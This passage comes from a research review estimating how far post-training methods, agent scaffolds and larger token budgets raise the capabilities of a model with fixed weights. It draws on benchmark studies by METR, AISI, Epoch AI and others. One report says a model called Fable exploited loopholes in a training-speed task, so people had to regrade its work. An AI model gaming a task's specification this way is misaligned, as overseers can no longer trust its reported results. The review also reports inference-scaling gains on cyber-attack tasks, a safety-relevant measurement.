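|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.6% | 1 |
| Majority voting | 75.3% | 2.1 |
| Retrieval, with a second model ranking the results | 77.7% | 3.6 |
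| Both | 81.0% | 8.1 |
| Both, with more varied documents across attempts | 82.1% | 11.1 |

Davidson and colleagues had expected diminishing returns, with a combined gain well below the product of the separate ones. Here, measured in training compute, the combined gain is 8.1, slightly above the product of about 7.5. In percentage points, though, the two techniques add 3.7 and 6.1 separately and 9.4 together, slightly less than the sum. Whether returns are diminishing can depend on the unit because the MMLU curve flattens towards the top, where each further point takes more training compute.

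The same Llama model's gain from retrieval also varied too much between tasks for a single multiplier to describe. With the results ranked, retrieval raised its score from 1.5% to 74.0% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, but only from 30.6% to 34.8% on GPQA.

Results from AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 programming system, are less encouraging about combining techniques. Its developers added six techniques in sequence to a model with a billion weights, and the share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. The gain came from three of the six, and each of the others lowered the score slightly. A long list of published techniques may therefore include many that add nothing once the best ones are in use.

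### A forecast of how the gains accumulate

Lifland and colleagues wanted to know how much more capable a model becomes in the years after someone releases or steals its weights. Working for SaferAI, which assesses risks from AI, they extended the 2023 review to estimate a trend over time.

They first adjusted each gain to a hypothetical "average task". A technique that helped in only some areas counted for less, so they reduced a web-browsing gain of 20 on question answering to 8 overall. Then they guessed how well each technique would combine with earlier ones in its class, and expressed the guess as an exponent between 0 and 1. For example, few-shot prompting had a gain of 26, and they gave chain of thought a gain of 3 and an exponent of 0.5, so the total for prompting was 26 × 3^0.5, or about 45.

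To combine the five classes, they sorted the totals from largest to smallest and discounted each one more heavily than the last:

total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴), with M = 0.6

By late 2023, their totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula combines these into a gain of about 45,000, whereas multiplying them would give about 860 million. The result therefore depends heavily on the discount, and Lifland and colleagues call their value of M arbitrary.

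The fitted trend was a tenfold gain per year. Other values of M that the paper considered defensible gave gains of 4 to 40 times per year. The paper warns that the work contains "a lot of (not always well-justified) guess-work" and asks readers not to take the number too seriously.

There are good reasons to think tenfold is too high for a model with fixed weights. The techniques came from papers about many models, and researchers move on to techniques that suit newer and larger ones, so the trend doesn't follow any one model and could hide diminishing returns. Spending on inference also grew over the period. Lifland and colleagues meant to exclude techniques that multiply the cost of running a model by more than 100, but their list includes LATS at about 160 times and a verifier at 200 times. They expected the missing techniques and other omissions to roughly cancel out these biases, but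 had no data to check this.

They also point out that the gain must eventually stop growing on some tasks. They think it is practically impossible to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming without new pretraining, which would limit the gain on that task to less than a factor of 10,000. A gain that grew tenfold each year would reach that factor in four years.

Lifland's later estimate, which covers all software progress, including better pretraining methods, is lower. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives his best guess as about 6.3 times a year. An estimate based only on improvements at a fixed level of compute was about 4 times a year, from a very small sample. These rates aren't defined in quite the same way as the SaferAI trend, but it would be odd if post-training techniques alone were worth more than all software progress together.

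By the end of the SaferAI project, Lifland and colleagues had come to doubt that training compute was a suitable unit for measuring these gains. A model without internet access can't complete a task that requires acting on the internet, however much compute went into its training, so no compute multiplier can describe the benefit of connecting it. They recommend holding the base model fixed, trying combinations of techniques and tracking the raw scores.

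### Re-estimates for reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) applies the 2023 measure to this change. The analysts fitted a curve of benchmark scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the first of the new models. On GPQA Diamond, they estimated about 9 times as much. Across three mathematics and science benchmarks and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central figure of around 10.

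That is in the same range as many of the 2023 estimates, but the improvement is broader. Only about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than five points. The exceptions included creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks whose answers are easy to check, which are also the easiest to train on, so the improvement may be less broad in ordinary work.

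Only part of the tenfold gain applies to a model with fixed weights. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with extended thinking on or off using the same weights. Epoch AI compared both settings with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the uncertain assumption that 3.7 is 3.5 with added reasoning training. The added training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so if the total gain is 10, each is worth a factor of about 3. The share from training is probably an overestimate, because even with extended thinking off, 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5.

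Reasoning training also undermines the rule that post-training takes little compute compared with pretraining. Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that the reasoning training of DeepSeek-R1, an open model with scores close to o1's, used about 20% as much compute as pretraining its base model. Far fewer groups can afford that much compute than could afford the 0.1% typical of 2023.

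If post-training had been making pretraining compute several times more valuable each year, the best scores at a given level of compute should have risen on most benchmarks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with thousands of open models. For each level of pretraining compute, it estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed, then checked whether the estimate from one period still held in the next. The estimates mostly held on tests of knowledge and general reasoning. On MATH Level 5, this score kept rising, mainly for models with the most pretraining compute.

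Zhang and colleagues also found that models with no post-training were already fairly close to the limit on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but far below it on MATH Level 5. This is good evidence against a rapid yearly gain from post-training across all tasks, but weaker evidence about capped models in general. The study compares different pretrained models rather than following one, and it evaluates them all with the same pipeline, so the benefit of a better scaffold wouldn't appear.

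*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), an AI governance paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, still cites the 2023 review for the claim that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute. It doesn't specify the result, but the closest match is Minerva, for which a fitted curve gave a gain of 1,700 times on MATH. The same kind of curve gave a gain of only 5 times on easier mathematics problems, and 1.2 million times on MATH once Minerva also used majority voting. Davidson and colleagues themselves called some of these estimates implausibly high, and Goemans and colleagues call for better metrics.

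## Experiments that change only the scaffold

A more direct way to measure these gains is to keep the model the same, change the software around it and compare the raw scores, as Lifland and colleagues recommended. METR did something close to this in 2024 with GPT-4 on 195 tasks, which included solving programming puzzles, repairing broken servers and answering science questions that the agent could research online. METR started with a simple scaffold that let the model run commands and Python code. The pretrained GPT-4, with an example of an agent at work added to its prompt, scored 5%. The June 2023 version, which had gone through OpenAI's post-training, scored 30% with the same scaffold.

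METR then kept the June 2023 version and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's chat format, adjusted the prompts, and added tools for file editing, web browsing and structured reasoning. In the final scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at every step and a reward model chose one. These changes raised the score to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Part of the gain may not be due to the scaffold, because the reward model was a copy of GPT-4 that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, and running it roughly doubled the number of tokens.

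On these figures, OpenAI's training improved performance about three times as much as METR's own work did. That ratio is rough because the researchers spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model, so its 5% is probably too low. They also could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public interface, and they expected that substantial improvement was still possible. Two open-source agents, AutoGPT and one built with the LangChain library, scored noticeably lower than METR's simple scaffold with the same model, so adding software around a model can easily make it perform worse.

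### Recent comparisons that find little difference

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer commercial scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, each tuned to the company's own models. Some readers of METR's time horizons suspect that its plainer scaffolds understate what the models can do. In February 2026, METR tested this by comparing Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex with the same models in its usual scaffolds. It normally ran Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. For GPT-5 it used Triframe, in which the model proposes several actions at each step, rates them and carries out the best one.

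To see whether chance could explain the differences, METR recalculated the time horizons many times from random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, almost a tie, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget to 32 million barely changed its result.

METR compared each product with whichever of its own two scaffolds appears to work better for that model, which made the comparison more demanding. Preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. The products also ran without the programmers who normally supervise them. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further help, although there was no user to reply. The test is therefore good evidence about long tasks without supervision, but weaker evidence about how people usually work with these products.

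An experiment that finds no difference may be too small to detect one. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a set of command-line jobs. For a given model, scores differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 points. But each task was worth 2 points, and the 95% interval for the largest gap ran from 0 to 18.

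The difference in token use was more striking, with a scaffold called OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as one called Goose. Some of that gap probably comes from how the tokens were counted. Agents normally resend the conversation so far with every call to the model, but Goose's reported totals work out at roughly 500 to 750 tokens per turn, which seems too few to include it.

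*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 80 tasks from a private suite of 256, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. Each model ran in its developer's own scaffold and in a neutral one called deepagents. Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's scaffold than in the neutral one (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5), and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's (−4.4 to +6.9). With intervals this wide, either type of scaffold could still have a moderate advantage.

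The near-tie for Opus 4.8 also comes from two large differences that nearly cancel out. Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points behind on 61 tasks from real code repositories and 23.7 points ahead on 19 programming contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data. If it is real, the overall average depends mostly on the mix of tasks. With equal numbers of both kinds, Anthropic's scaffold would have led by about 7 points.

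Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured the role of chance by running seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, then rerunning most of the same combinations with nothing changed. mini-SWE-agent, the simplest of the three scaffolds, gives the model a single command-line tool and is about 100 lines of Python, according to Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost*. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold typically turned a pass into a fail, or the reverse, on 13% of tasks. Rerunning the same scaffold also changed the result on 13%, while changing the model did so on 26%.

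Most of these changes cancelled out, and no scaffold led consistently. If a scaffold suited certain tasks, it should have done better on the same ones in both runs. Liu and Han checked this for two of the models, looking at tasks that only one of a pair of scaffolds solved in each run. The same scaffold succeeded both times on five tasks, and a different one succeeded each time on seven, which is about what chance would produce.

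The study's best statistical evidence comes from 445 other tasks in the same benchmark. Averaged over four models, Claude Code scored 0.2 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, and the 90% interval excluded an average difference of more than 2 points in either direction. The limits are looser for individual models, with a gap of more than 5 points ruled out in eight of twelve comparisons.

A single run can be misleading even with hundreds of tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a difference that was statistically significant in that run alone but not when Liu and Han combined both runs. They also cite a study in which scores from ten reruns of an unchanged setup varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The 2.4-point advantage over Claude Code that Zhipu AI advertises for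 its own scaffold is within that range.

Liu and Han calculate that a comparison using only 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a 5-point difference four times in five. Many published gains are smaller than their experiments could reliably detect, and many null results come from experiments that could have missed a useful gain.

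At least for some models, cost varied more across scaffolds than accuracy did. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in Claude Code as in OpenCode, but did not solve detectably more tasks. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every call to the model, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But with Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

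Other coding experiments mostly had similar results. Dickson reports that HarnessTax, a study from Berkeley and Arena with seven models and three scaffolds, also found differences of only a few points. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored almost the same in three scaffolds, although another model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the others. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) ran many models in one common scaffold and matched or beat the developers' published scores in 61 of 66 cases. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave four models 58 chains of programming requests, and none did better in any of three fuller scaffolds than in mini-SWE-agent.

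All these experiments compare scaffolds that already exist, so they can't rule out a much better one. There is a little evidence on how fast coding scaffolds improve. Liu and Han cite a study that ran a fixed model with 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold. The model's score did not rise significantly, and token use nearly doubled.

### Large effects and their baselines

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reach a very different conclusion. They analysed results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost for the same model in more than one scaffold. Typically it compares a scaffold made for the benchmark with a general-purpose one, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. In the most extreme cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of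 performance otherwise falls about tenfold a year, so switching to the specialised scaffold in those cases would be worth two years of progress.

That figure is for cost, so it doesn't contradict a finding that accuracy hardly changes. The figure also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues compare almost everything with one general-purpose scaffold, so a hundredfold saving may reflect that scaffold's inefficiency as much as the specialised scaffold's quality. They acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that a scaffold made for a benchmark may fit its tasks too closely to work well elsewhere.

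The leaderboard analysis also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did, after allowing for price and benchmark. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, by contrast, the choice of task explained 32% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold only 0.3%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* compared three capable coding scaffolds on one kind of work, while the leaderboard compares specialised scaffolds with a general one across many kinds. Better models also tend to cost more, so allowing for price probably removes some of the variation that would otherwise be attributed to the model.

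*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* reports one of the largest accuracy gaps from a planned experiment. GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. On its harder questions, Opus 4.7 scored 56% in a ReAct loop and 84% in a scaffold that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. These scores exclude attempts spoiled by a software fault, and counting those as failures reduces the gap from 28 points to 14.

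The ReAct agent also had a web browser instead of the other scaffold's search tool, and it had no text editor, so the 28-point difference reflects both tools and control flow. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 75.2% with the planner-actor-rater scaffold and 86.0% on the same 86 questions with a scaffold that writes a complete plan before it starts. These two scaffolds had the same tools, so the 11-point difference comes from prompts and control flow alone. It is still larger than the differences most of the coding studies found.

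The largest change is in *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026), which connected OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, to a benchmark of 350 software bugs in two ways. With the minimal connection, GLM 5.1 had to write its changes as a patch, a text in a strict format that lists the lines to alter, and it solved 19.3% of the bugs. With the full connection, it edited the files directly and ordinary software produced the patch. The model solved 71.2% of the bugs this way.

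Nearly all of that 52-point gain came from GLM 5.1 producing patches that the benchmark's software could apply. With the minimal connection, the software couldn't apply the patch for 69.1% of the bugs. GLM 5.1 solved about 62% of the remaining bugs, not far below its success rate with the full connection, so it could already fix most of the bugs.

Zheng and colleagues then gave every scaffold a full connection and ran each combination three times. The table omits a seventh scaffold, a version of GenericAgent that an AI model developed using feedback from the same test tasks.

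| Scaffold | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1% | 62.8% | 81.7% |
| OpenClaw | 71.2% | 60.9% | 79.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7% | 58.3% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1% | 56.8% | 76.5% |
| nanobot | 68.7% | 52.5% | 79.6% |
| GenericAgent | 62.9% | 38.5% | 71.5% |

These differences are too large and consistent to be noise. Hermes Agent came first and GenericAgent last with every model. But much of the spread comes from GenericAgent. Without it, the range shrinks from 10.2 points to 4.4 for GLM 5.1, from 24.3 to 10.3 for Qwen, and from 10.2 to 5.6 for DeepSeek. GenericAgent was also by far the cheapest. With GLM 5.1, it cost $86 for the whole benchmark, while the others in the table cost at least $338, so it may have scored lower partly because it did less work on each bug.

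ClawBeat's *Fryday #8* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a Medium article, reports a still wider range for a GLM model. It lists scores from 23.2% to 52.4% for GLM-5.2 across ten scaffolds on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks. The summary doesn't explain how the experimenters connected each scaffold or how often they ran it. The range is weak evidence about the scaffolds themselves, because a connection made a difference of 52 points in *Claw-SWE-Bench* and the newer GLM-5.3's score hardly changed between scaffolds in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*.

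*ClawsBench* (2026) varied the strength of the baseline within one experiment on office work in simulated workspaces. Without the benchmark's added support for agents, GPT-5.4 scored 29 points higher in Codex than in OpenClaw, and Opus 4.6 scored 17 points higher in Claude Code. With the support, the leads fell to 6 points and 1 point. People could therefore get most of Codex's 29-point gain by improving OpenClaw instead, which a test without the support would not have shown.

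Some large gains remain even against a strong baseline. *SpatialBench* (2025) tests the analysis of spatial biology data, which record where molecules are in a tissue. Opus 4.5 scored 23.3 points higher in the Latch agent, a scaffold specialised for this work, than in a basic one, and 13.6 points higher than in Claude Code. The improvement was mainly on tasks with many steps. Developers train their models heavily on software tasks, so a coding scaffold may add little, but a scaffold for an unusual field can supply methods and tools that the model would otherwise have to work out.

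### Scaffolds that suit some models and not others

An average close to zero can include large gains for some models and large losses for others. On Liu and Han's larger set of tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. On the 45 hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent over two runs.

The loss probably came from how the two scaffolds handled responses that reached the limit on output length. Claude Code asked Qwen to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit and repeated the affected tasks, successful attempts rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. They have no similar explanation for DeepSeek's gain, which fell to under 2 points on the larger set of tasks.

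A model can also become dependent on one scaffold during training. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when run in another, while models without that fine-tuning varied far less. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic gains from training Claude inside Claude Code while adjusting the scaffold to Claude. If so, outsiders who obtained only the weights would get less out of them than Anthropic does.

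The evidence that models perform better in their own developer's scaffold is mixed. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office tasks in several languages, Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) found that Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on two benchmarks but not on a third, and that GPT never got its highest score in Codex. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks in DeepSeek's own scaffold and 19 to 23 in others.

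The evidence is clearer that a scaffold made for one company's models can hold back another's. *ShellBench* (2026) ran eleven models on everyday tasks in five scaffolds. In Claude Code, Muse Wonder Full scored 9.2 points below its own average across the scaffolds, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 8.2 points below its own. OpenClaw, which is not tied to one developer's models, had the most even effect. Scores in it typically differed from a model's average by 1.4 points, compared with 4.7 in Claude Code. The largest single loss in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* also occurred in another company's scaffold, with GLM-5.3-Flash scoring 29.3 points lower in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent. But in every fuller scaffold, the model more often broke tests that had been passing, so the problem was not limited to Codex.

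These interactions can change which model looks best. *Finding the Right Fit* found that on Terminal-Bench, Claude beat GPT in the OpenHands scaffold but lost by up to 30 points in three others. *When Agents Fail* (2026) tested four models on 45 software bugs, with four attempts at each, and found that two models did best in Codex and the other two in OpenCode. With so few bugs, some of these rankings may be due to chance.

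Anyone who wants the most from a capped model should therefore try several scaffolds on that model. The highest score tends to be partly luck, so they should rerun the best scaffold, preferably on held-out tasks, before counting the whole difference in scores as a gain.

### Whether stronger models gain less

Scaffolds plausibly matter less as models improve, because a strong model can plan, check its work and manage its files without special software. If so, the part of the elicitation gap due to scaffolds should be small for a model capped near human level.

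micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, tested the idea on data from Ramp, a business software company. Ramp had run models both in their developers' own scaffolds and in a generic one with only a command line. Opus 5.5 scored 3.4 points higher in the generic scaffold and Claude Fable 5.2 only 0.4 lower, while the weaker GPT-6 Luna scored 9.8 lower. Across 13 models, the score on a general index of intelligence explained about 30% of the variation in the loss, with a p-value of 0.051.

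That is suggestive at best. Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra have nearly the same index scores, 41 and 42, but Muse Wonder lost 0.8 points and GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8. The two strongest examples on one side are Anthropic models, and two of the three models with the largest losses are OpenAI's. With only 13 models, a difference between companies could easily look like an effect of intelligence.

*Beyond the Model* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing models from one family. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 with the newer Qwen3.7-Max. That is a drop from about 18 tasks to 8, which could be due to chance. The paper reports the same tendency on SWE-bench Verified, where fuller scaffolds helped weaker models more.

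Experiments that remove parts of a scaffold support the same conclusion. Liu and Han took away Claude Code's file-editing tools, then its command line, and also tried a release from a year earlier. Each time, the number of tasks Opus 5 solved, out of 45, stayed within one of its usual result. Models with little context need more help managing it, and Liu and Han cite a study in which a context-management package nearly doubled a small model's score when the model's context window was only 20,000 tokens.

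Some narrowing is inevitable as scores approach 100%, because less room remains for improvement. Comparing odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, can allow for this. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, the weakest of the three models, Qwen 3.6-flash, gained most even on this scale. Moving from GenericAgent to Hermes Agent multiplied its odds by 2.7, compared with 1.6 for GLM 5.1 and 1.8 for the strongest model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so gains did not fall steadily as model strength rose.

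Outside coding, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* provides direct evidence against the idea that more capable models are less sensitive to the scaffold. The paper had predicted, before data collection, that they would be. With the faulty attempts removed, the prediction held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model was the most sensitive. The difference in tools could explain much of the size of these gaps. It doesn't explain as well why Opus's gap was as large as Haiku's only on the harder questions, unless tools matter most on those questions.

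*PolyWorkBench* found a similar pattern. Scores for Opus 4.8 ranged over 22.5 points across four scaffolds, while those for GLM-5.1 stayed within 1 point. But GLM-5.1's scores varied by 10 points in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, so a model can be insensitive to the scaffold on one set of tasks and sensitive to it on another.

*Finding the Right Fit* offers a partial explanation. It found that models start almost all repairs themselves, and that success often depends on whether the scaffold reports a failure in a form they can use. A strong model may no longer need a scaffold to prompt it to plan or retry, but it still can't respond to an error that the scaffold doesn't report. For general coding work, then, a strong model would probably gain only a few points from switching between well-made scaffolds. Gains can be larger on harder or less familiar work, where the GAIA and biology experiments both found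 improvements of more than 10 points for some of the best models of their time.

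## Experiments that change only the inference budget

METR saw almost no benefit from quadrupling Claude Code's token budget, but in 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found large gains from bigger budgets. These findings are compatible because METR started from 8 million tokens, and most of AISI's gains on software tasks came below 10 million.

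### How AISI varied the budget

The main experiment in AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, with up to 100 tasks from each. Every model had ten runs per task in the same scaffold. After each submission, the model received feedback on whether its answer was right in five of the runs, and only confirmation that the answer had been saved in the other five. Token caps ranged from 5 million to 30 million per run.

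The researchers let every run continue towards the cap and recorded how many tokens it had used when it first submitted a right answer, so they did not need separate runs for each budget. The score at 1 million tokens is the share of runs that had succeeded by that point. A model told it had only 1 million tokens might have used them differently, so this method may understate what a model can do with a small budget.

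A run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even when the model couldn't tell which one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks, so a user who needs a single answer would often get worse results than those reported.

According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the software benchmarks Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Pro. But many evaluators already allow more than 1 million tokens on these tests, so the table shows how much performance improved over the largest budgets evaluators usually allow.

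| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's cap (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software tasks) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

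The 1.3 points for Terminal-Bench probably understate how much normal test conditions miss, because 7.3 million tokens corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, and the median limit is only 15 minutes.

The small gain on SWE-bench Pro is hard to interpret because few runs used the extra tokens. AISI's software stopped a run if the model submitted three equivalent answers in a row. With feedback, only 0.3% of runs on this benchmark reached the 30-million-token cap. Without feedback, repetition ended at least 92% of runs on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench. We therefore can't infer much from this experiment about what these models could do with 30 million tokens if something kept them trying new approaches.

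Performance kept improving up to larger budgets on cybersecurity tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern, with no plateau, for seven models attacking two simulated networks.

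### From 40 minutes to four hours

AISI also estimated time horizons on its cyber tasks, using an 80% success rate. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. If the horizon grows as a power of the budget, the exponent is:

ln(240/40) / ln(50/2.5) = ln 6 / ln 20 ≈ 0.6

Doubling the budget would then multiply the horizon by about 1.5, and doubling the horizon would take about 3.2 times as many tokens.

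Many different curves pass through two points, so two points don't establish a law. AISI's estimate for the best current models rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, which gives a similar exponent of 0.65, but it uses the same two budgets and so can't show what happens between or beyond them. The 14-hour figure is also an extrapolation if the tasks are those in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, where the longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more.

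The exponent may change with the budget. The researcher Toby Ord, judging by eye from published curves, estimated in February 2026 that some models' horizons at first grow as the fifth power of compute or faster. They grow much more slowly at high budgets. An exponent of 0.6 could be the average of a steep part of the curve and a nearly flat part, in which case it would overstate the benefit of going beyond 50 million tokens.

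### Why longer tasks need more tokens

A longer task usually takes more steps, and each step lengthens the conversation that the agent resends. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the agent processes a total of 55,000 tokens over ten steps and about 5 million over 100. AISI's scaffold replaced earlier turns with a summary once the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, and from then on the total should grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

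AISI took 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks and compared the time a skilled person would need for each with the fewest tokens any model had used to complete it. Tasks that take a person a minute needed thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks needed millions, and a week-long task would need billions. Individual tasks varied a lot around this trend. An attack on one simulated corporate network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

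A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. If an agent needs 3 million tokens to read a company's code and run its tests, it will fail under a cap of 2.5 million however capable it is. In such cases, raising the cap lets the agent use capability it already has. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* attributes part of the rise in token use across the industry to models completing larger tasks, which would cost more with human workers too, and only part to using more tokens on the same task.

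*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, helps explain why average scores rise smoothly as the token budget grows. It found that the number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies within a fairly narrow range, so the chance of solving that task rises steeply around a particular budget. That budget differs from task to task, so the average rises gradually. A smooth average can therefore hide that, at any given budget, extra tokens do almost nothing for most tasks.

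### Why newer models gain more

Older models often stopped making progress long before they ran out of tokens. AISI attributes this to losing track of what they had done, failing to recover from mistakes and planning poorly. If an agent had a 20% chance of making a fatal mistake in every million tokens, for example, only 11% of its runs would get through 10 million tokens without one. For a newer model with a 5% chance, the figure would be 60%, so the same increase in budget would help it far more.

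Newer models gained clearly more points from each tenfold increase in tokens on FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the cyber tasks, but the trend was weak or absent on the other three benchmarks. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2026 analysis from an AI risk research institute, found no consistent trend in the gain per token, but did find that newer models plateau at larger budgets. The evidence that newer models keep improving at larger budgets is therefore stronger than the evidence that they consistently improve faster.

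The inference budget can therefore distort comparisons between models. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend in cyber time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Progress looks slower at the smaller budget partly because the test stops the newest models too soon.

*fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* gave each model 100 million tokens to shorten the time needed to train a small image classifier. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the best existing solution. The newer Fable cut the time by 7.6%, from 1.98 seconds to 1.828, although people had to regrade its work because it also exploited loopholes in the task.

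### Where more effort stops helping

Extra tokens are most useful when an agent can find out whether its last attempt worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models had no tools and could only rethink their answers. Resubmitting added 25.2 points when AISI told them whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it did not. On SWE-bench Pro, the corresponding gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. The difference is probably smaller there because the agent can run the code itself. An exam-taker would not normally have an answer key, so the 25.2-point gain is a poor guide to ordinary use.

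On HealthBench, all six models reached a plateau within the usual 16,000 tokens. Doctors wrote the grading criteria, but models given feedback saw only their total points, not which criteria they had missed. Without feedback, models sometimes reached a good answer and then made it worse. Weak feedback may have caused the plateau, but the models may also have lacked medical knowledge, or the small model that applied the criteria may not have given better answers higher scores.

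Splitting a token budget across several short runs sometimes works better than spending it all on one long run. AISI compared the success rate of one long run with the pass@10 of ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget. With the full budget, splitting raised success on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on SWE-bench Pro only from 67.3% to 70.1%. On SWE-bench Pro, ten runs did not outperform one until the total reached at least 23 million tokens, presumably because shorter runs ended before the agent could finish. Newer models generally gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse with it on FrontierMath.

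In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) studied the same choice on 14 tasks with no known best solution, such as packing shapes tightly or making code run faster. Four agents worked on each task in five sessions of 100 million tokens. The researchers compared the best solutions found at different budgets and converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

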